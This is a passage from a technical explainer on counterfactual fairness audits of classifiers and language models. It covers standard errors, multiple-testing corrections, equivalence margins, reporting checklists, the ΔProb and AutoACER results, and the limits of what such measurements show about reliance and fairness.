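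Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.2, so the difference between two answers has a variance of 0.4. With 400 records and one answer to each version, the standard error is 0.032. With 20 answers to each version, it is 0.0075. Using the same number of queries on 8,000 different records would give 0.0071, so new records reduce the error slightly more, if the auditor has them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that averaging makes paired comparisons much more precise. On a test of 164 coding problems, averaging reduced the standard error from about 4% to between 1% and 2%.

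The mean absolute difference needs far more answers. In the same example, 20 answers to each version still leave noise with a standard deviation of 0.14, which would produce a mean absolute difference of about 0.11 even if the true effect were zero. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly avoids this noise when the model answers without reasoning first.

The model's settings can change the result as well. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, varying the harmful share up to three quarters. With reasoning off, the model's answers to test questions shifted steadily as that share grew, but with reasoning on, it answered much like a model trained only on correct advice. An audit of a model with reasoning on may therefore not apply to a cheaper service that runs the same model with reasoning off.

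### Testing several attributes

If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no attribute has an effect, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The audit of customer calls covered 18 models and 13 attributes. Testing each of the 234 combinations at the 5% level would produce about 12 false findings if no attribute had an effect.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, $m$. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits a first search for attributes to investigate further. With any of these methods, $m$ has to include every test the auditor ran, not just the ones they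 report.

### Showing that reliance is negligible

A result that is not significantly different from zero does not show that reliance is negligible, because the test set may be too small to detect it. To support that claim, the auditor fixes a margin $\delta$ in advance and starts from the opposite assumption, that the true effect $\Delta$ is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta$$

The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects of $\delta$ or more and one to rule out effects of $-\delta$ or less. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that a classifier passes both tests at the 5% level exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For a signed mean of 0.006 with a standard error of 0.005, that interval is −0.002 to 0.014. The classifier therefore passes with $\delta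 = 0.02$ but fails with $\delta = 0.01$, even though the effect is not significantly different from zero.

*Classification testing* (2026) points out that no result can pass if the standard error is too large for the margin. With a margin of 0.01, the standard error must be below 0.0061. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the true effect is zero, the auditor needs about 860 records for an 80% chance of passing.

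*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends taking the margin from regulators' existing tolerances. It argues that ordinary significance tests flag trivial differences in large datasets and miss serious ones in small datasets. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses a tolerance but reverses the burden of proof, so a system passes unless the data show that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. This is reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, but a pass can't support a claim that reliance is negligible.

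Without an official tolerance, the margin should depend on the decision. UTICalc recommends a catheter at a risk of 2%, so a margin of 2 percentage points would be far too wide. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points because the differences that mattered were between 30 and 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7.

Large effects in opposite directions may cancel, leaving the signed mean within the margin. The upper confidence limit for the mean absolute difference should therefore be below the margin too. Random noise in the edits makes this second condition harder to meet, so the noise is unlikely to cause a false pass. Failed edits are a greater risk, because a record whose attribute never changed usually adds a difference close to zero.

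### What to report

Another team can repeat the audit if the report states

- the classifier's version, the date of the test, the decision threshold, and settings such as temperature and reasoning;
- where the test records came from, how many there were, the mix of people, and whether any of the records could have been in the training data;
- the attribute's values, the direction of change, and what else could change with it, including any causal graph and equations;
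- the generator's version, its code or full instructions, the random seeds, and the number of counterfactuals for each record;
- how many edits failed in each group, and the rules for retrying or discarding them;
- who or what checked the edits, the share that passed, and the results for placebo edits;
- the signed mean, the mean absolute difference and the switch rate, with confidence intervals, for everyone and for each group;
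- how the auditor calculated the intervals, including the unit of resampling, the number of resamples, and the number of answers to each prompt;
- every comparison the auditor ran, the correction for multiple tests, and any equivalence margin, with the reason for choosing it;
- where to find the pairs and their predictions or, if privacy rules out sharing them, the code and a set of artificial records to run it on.

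## Saying what the number shows about reliance

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues compared several ways of training classifiers not to rely on a spurious attribute. They measured each classifier's accuracy and its ΔProb, the average change in predicted probability when the attribute changes. The most accurate classifier did not always rely least on the attribute.

They used three main datasets:

- short synthetic texts, in which words for fruit or flowers affected the label and words for film genres were spurious;
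- pictures of 3s and 4s, in which digit and colour determined the label and rotation was spurious;
- tweets to classify as positive or negative, in which the spurious attribute was the author's race, inferred from dialect. GPT-3.5 rewrote each tweet to make the counterfactual version.

The researchers made several versions of each dataset, with a correlation $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 0.99. For the pictures and tweets, $\kappa$ is the share of records in which the attribute matches the label. At 0.5 the attribute is no help in predicting the label, but at 0.99 a classifier could get 99% of records right from the attribute alone. The researchers therefore used average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracy on records that match and the accuracy on records that do not. A classifier that used only the attribute would get 100% of the matching records right and 0% of the others, an average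 of 50%.

On the digit pictures, most methods had similar average group accuracy, but AutoACER, the researchers' own method, had a much lower ΔProb. On the tweets, the most accurate method was Mouli+CAD, which looks for spurious attributes and adds counterfactual records with unchanged labels to the training data. But its ΔProb was higher than that of a classifier with ordinary training, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked a method that increased reliance on race cues.

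The researchers could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. It disappeared when they halved the original tweets before adding the counterfactuals, which kept the total the same as in ordinary training. It remained when they kept all the tweets but trained on a random half of the enlarged set at each iteration, so extra training steps do not explain it, though a greater variety of text might. Combining the two methods kept the gain and brought ΔProb below that of ordinary training, so the gain did not depend on race cues.

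The exact values of ΔProb for the tweets are less reliable than the comparison between methods. GPT-3.5 often changed capital letters and punctuation along with the dialect, and in one published example it added a hashtag. A classifier may have responded to those changes too.

### Why accuracy and reliance can differ

Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls, while ΔProb depends on how far the prediction moves. Suppose two classifiers score tweets with these log-odds:

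$$\text{cautious: } 0.4T + 0.2R \qquad\qquad \text{confident: } 2T + R$$

Here $T$ is +1 if the classifier reads the words as positive and −1 if it reads them as negative, and $R$ is +1 or −1 depending on the dialect. $T$ has the larger weight in both classifiers, so the words decide the outcome. Suppose the cautious classifier reads 80% of tweets in each dialect correctly and the confident one reads 85% correctly. The confident classifier is then more accurate for both dialects, but changing the dialect of a tweet that it reads as positive moves its prediction from 0.95 to 0.73, while the same change moves the cautious classifier's prediction only from 0.65 to 0.55.

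A measure of error that uses the probabilities themselves would register this reliance, but often only faintly. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the mean squared error of a prediction $h$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar{h})^2]$$

where $y$ is the true outcome and $\bar{h}$ is the prediction averaged over the values of the spurious feature, with the other features fixed. The last term is the error that comes from relying on the spurious feature. The split is valid if, in the data where the classifier is used, the spurious feature adds no information about the outcome to what the other features already provide.

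If the attribute has two values that are equally common whatever the other features are, each prediction differs from the average of the two predictions by half the prediction difference. The last term is then a quarter of the mean squared difference. A difference of 0.22 for everyone would add only 0.012 to the error, whereas always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. On test data where the correlation still holds, relying on the attribute may reduce the error.

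Recent work also finds that much larger models can have similar accuracy but different reliance. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) had language models make predictions about patients and measured the models' reliance on a proxy, a field correlated with group membership. Two sets of examples in the prompt led to similar error rates (27.3% and 25.8%) but reliance of +10.1 and −8.1 points. In another test, the models' accuracy varied by about 2 points and their reliance by 16.7. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that two image classifiers, both accurate on a task involving glasses, relied on different spurious features. The paper adds that searching for spurious features is less informative when a classifier is inaccurate, because many of its mistakes come from not having learned the task.

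### What value the measure should have

For a spurious attribute, the right prediction difference is zero. An attribute that affects the true label should also affect the prediction, and Kumar and colleagues' synthetic texts show by how much. The probability of a positive label depended on the choice between fruit and flowers and on one other factor:

| Words in the text | Other factor = 0 | Other factor = 1 |
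|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Flowers | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Changing fruit to flowers raises the probability by 0.29 in both columns, so a classifier responds correctly if its prediction also rises by 0.29. If its prediction does not change, it ignores useful information, and if its prediction rises by 0.60, it responds too strongly.

AutoACER is designed to match such targets. It estimates $T$, the attribute's average effect on the label, and then penalises the classifier during training by the squared gap between $T$ and the change in its prediction when the attribute is changed. But $T$ is hard to estimate. In one version of the texts, the researchers removed the other factor, which was correlated with film genre, from the data. Because this confounder was now unobserved, genre appeared to affect the label although its true effect was zero.

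| $\kappa$ (factor and genre) | Simpler estimator | Neural estimator (Riesz) | $0.69(2\kappa - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The last column shows the source of the error. The missing factor raises the probability of a positive label by 0.69, and it is more common with one genre than the other by $2\kappa - 1$. Both estimators stayed close to the product of these two numbers, so they were measuring the effect of the missing factor, and more data would not have corrected them. When the data included the factor, the estimates at $\kappa = 0.99$ fell to 0.22 and 0.15. The estimated effect of fruit and flowers was close to 0.29 throughout. At the highest correlation, a developer who used the estimates made without the factor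 as targets would be training the classifier to respond more than twice as strongly to genre as to the words that mattered.

AutoACER still produced classifiers with a low ΔProb, even when the researchers deliberately set the target for genre to 1. They cite their proof that the method needs only a roughly correct ranking of the effects. But the proof covers a simple linear classifier with a different penalty, and the ranking here was wrong at high correlations.

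The printed formula for the penalty suggests another explanation. It subtracts the same $T$ whether the attribute changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Suppose half the records have each value, and having the attribute raises every prediction by $d$. The average penalty is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d - T)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-d - T)^2 = d^2 + T^2$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$, whatever the target. If the researchers' code follows this formula, the method pushes reliance towards zero even for attributes that should matter. Adjusting the sign for the direction of change, as in the signed mean difference, would fix this.

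An average target can also be wrong for every record. In the digit pictures, the effects of colour on 3s and 4s cancel, so a method that relied on the average would treat colour as spurious, although every label depends on it. A better measure of error compares each prediction difference $d_i$ with the change in the true probability for the same record, $\tau_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - \tau_i|$$

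For a spurious attribute, every $\tau_i$ is zero, so this is the mean absolute difference. For other attributes, an auditor can rarely know $\tau_i$ outside a simulation.

Kumar and colleagues' guarantee that the average effect is identifiable holds only for data generated in certain ways. Their method also has no guarantee when the label causes the features, as when a disease produces the signs visible on an X-ray.

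How much a classifier's predictions should depend on a protected attribute is a legal and ethical question as well as an empirical one, so even a perfect estimate of the attribute's true effect would not be enough to answer it. In Kusner and colleagues' loan example, a classifier that matched the true effect of race would carry employers' prejudice into lending decisions.

### Requests in which the attribute should matter

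Whether race or gender should change an open-ended answer depends on the request. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026) deals with this by labelling 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender.

| Label | Pairs | Suitable answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | The same content and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Different where the attribute is relevant | Notable female or male filmmakers |
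| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach | Advice before a blind date |

A language model assigned the labels by following a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels depend on contestable judgements about when a person's race or gender should change an answer.

The researchers first trained a small language model on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. They then applied standard reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the language model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers became more helpful, but the differences in response quality between groups widened. The starting model had treated the groups alike, but it was unhelpful to both. The researchers' own training methods slowed the widening but did not prevent it.

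The format of the test also mattered. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the model appeared less biased after standard training, but its open-ended answers got worse. One of the new methods did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but still produced unequal advice. When asked about the job of a change-management executive, the model gave a general description for a man but made gender inclusion a large part of the job for a woman.

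The evidence about open-ended answers comes from three language models used as judges. Each judge was given one answer at a time and had to predict whether it would have been different for the other group. After correcting for chance, the judges' agreement was only fair, so their average scores are more trustworthy than their verdict on any one answer.

It might seem simpler to compare the reward model's scores for the two answers in a pair, but those scores have no common scale. A reward model learns from people's choices between a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$, by minimising

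$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Adding 3 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves this quantity unchanged. If answers to a woman's question score 2 and 4 and answers to a man's score 5 and 7, the man may have received better answers, or his prompt may simply have a higher baseline.

To remove the baseline, the researchers swap the gendered words in one answer and score both versions under the same prompt, because the prompt alone can change the score. Identical answers scored about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, and the gap between male and female prompts was almost the same. The racial gap was 0.33 for answers written for the white prompt and 0.15 for those written for the Black prompt. The reward model therefore also favoured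 answers tailored to the person described, and a shared prompt does not remove that preference. The researchers compare the answers under both prompts, so neither prompt alone determines the result.

### From a small value to no reliance

A classifier can depend entirely on the attribute and still have a small prediction difference if its predictions vary little. Suppose it gives everyone with the attribute a probability of 0.51 and everyone else 0.49. The mean absolute difference is only 0.02, but the attribute determines every prediction and, with a threshold of 0.5, every decision. An auditor should compare the difference with the overall spread of the predictions and report the switch rate.

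The edits may also miss cues the classifier uses. For one set of online comments, Kumar and colleagues made counterfactuals by deleting words on a list, such as "he", "she" and "feminist" for gender. ΔProb was 0.10 or less for every training method. This result is evidence about the listed words, but the classifiers could still respond to other words that suggest the same attribute.

Borah and colleagues, who tested whether language models can predict which news claims people believe, likewise warn that a low switch rate does not guarantee fairness. Some of their prompts describe a person by the survey answers most common in that person's demographic group. Changing only the group's name would leave those answers in place, and a model could still rely on them. A low switch rate also did not mean that a model was accurate. Mistral and Qwen both had comparatively low rates, but on one dataset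 Mistral predicted 70% of people's judgements correctly and Qwen 96%.

An auditor can conclude that the tested edits changed the predictions for the tested records by less than a stated amount. To conclude that the classifier does not rely on the attribute, the auditor would also need evidence about other cues to the attribute and about features that the attribute affects.

### From a large value to unfairness

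A large difference in predictions may be correct. A classifier that predicts breast cancer should give a much lower probability when a patient's sex changes from female to male. Borah and colleagues likewise note, in discussing their switch rates, that demographic groups differ in which claims they believe, so a changed prediction does not always reflect a stereotype.

Before calling a large difference unfair, an auditor has to rule out errors in the edits, find out who is worse off after the change, and explain why the attribute should not affect this decision. Who is worse off may vary with the task, as it did with Chen and colleagues' edited photographs.

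Some large differences are mistakes but aren't unfair to any group. If an app that identifies birds depends on the colour of the sky, it will make errors, but the developers can fix them without having to decide whether the app discriminates against anyone.

### From the average to one person

De Lara and colleagues give an example in which the average gives no useful information about individuals. Each person has a background factor $U$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The feature $X$ equals $U$ for men and $1 - U$ for women. A classifier that does not use sex approves everyone whose $X$ is above 0.5.

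Half the men and half the women get approval, and $X$ has the same distribution in both groups. But a woman with $X = 0.8$ would have had $X = 0.2$ as a man, so she would not have got approval. Changing sex reverses everyone's decision in this way, so the switch rate is 100% even though the signed mean change in decisions is zero.

If the average prediction difference is 0.03, an auditor should not tell an applicant that her sex changed her score by 0.03, because her own difference could be 0.30 or have the opposite sign. Even her own difference is reliable only if her counterfactual record is right. To make a claim about one person, the auditor should create several counterfactual versions of that person's record, check each one, and report the range of prediction differences.

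### From one test set to deployment

A change in the correlation between the attribute and the label can sharply reduce accuracy without changing reliance. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on records where the attribute matches the label and 60% accurate on the rest. If they match in 90% of the test records, overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$. If they later match in only half of records, accuracy falls to 77.5%. The classifier has not changed, and its average prediction difference also stays the same if it is equally large for matching and non-matching records. Measuring reliance can therefore help people anticipate a fall in accuracy that the test set does not show, but the size of the fall depends on the new correlation.

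The average difference can change if the classifier is deployed on a different mix of people. With language models, it can also change with the prompt. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* found that reliance was 14.6 points lower with twelve examples in the prompt than with eighty, although that set of twelve happened to contain an unusual correlation. When each field gave distinct information, showing more fields raised the reliance of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, from 15.7 to 23.2 points. An audit result from one prompt may therefore not hold for a product that uses another.

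### Passing by choosing the counterfactuals

De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier with demographic parity can pass under some choice of counterfactuals. Their proof also shows how someone could cheat, by pairing each woman with a randomly chosen man who received the same decision. Parity makes each decision equally common among women and men, so the pairing covers everyone, and the decision never changes within a pair.

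Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. A classifier approves the 50 qualified men. Among the women, it approves the 50 who live in the north of the city, of whom only 25 are qualified. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%.

| How the auditor pairs women with men | Women whose decision changes |
|---|---|
| Same qualifications | 50 of 100 |
| Same decision | 0 of 100 |

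With pairs matched on qualifications, 25 qualified women who were refused would have been approved as men, and 25 unqualified women who were approved would have been refused as men. Matching on the decision hides all these changes. Checking that the counterfactual men resemble real men would not reveal the trick, because as a group they have exactly the same features as the real men.

Passing with such pairs still shows that the classifier satisfies demographic parity, but not that it treats similar people alike.

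De Lara and colleagues argue that practitioners must be able to justify their counterfactuals unless legal experts have prescribed them. Four disclosures would make the trick easy to detect:

- the rule for making counterfactuals, with evidence that the auditor fixed it before seeing any predictions and did not use the classifier's output;
- the reason for the rule, including any causal assumptions;
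- the pairs themselves, or a summary of how they differ in features such as qualifications;
- every other rule the auditor tried, with its results.

In the job example, the published pairs would show 25 qualified women matched with unqualified men. The last disclosure also guards against a simpler abuse in text audits, which is to try ten lists of names and report only the one that produced the smallest difference.

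### Wording the claim

Suppose a lender's classifier has a field for sex, and an auditor has changed it in 400 records. The results, which are invented, would support this statement:

> We changed the sex field in the records of 400 people who applied in September 2026 and left every other field as it was. Version 3 of the classifier gave a probability of repayment 3.0 percentage points higher, on average, when the field said "male" than when it said "female" (95% interval: 2.0 to 4.0). The average size of the change, ignoring direction, was 6.0 points (5.2 to 6.8). The decision changed for 26 applicants, or 6.5% (4.5% to 9.4%). We did not measure how sex affects the prediction through income or employment.

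The same results would not support this one:

> The classifier is 97% free of sex bias. Being a woman costs each applicant 3 points.

The 3-point difference is an average, and the larger figure of 6.0 shows that some applicants' scores moved the other way. The difference also leaves out any effect that being a woman could have on the score through income and employment, which the auditor held fixed. Subtracting 3 from 100 does not give a percentage of fairness. If the auditor wants to call the difference unfair, the report must also give a reason, such as "The lender's policy prohibits any use of sex in credit decisions, so the difference should be zero."
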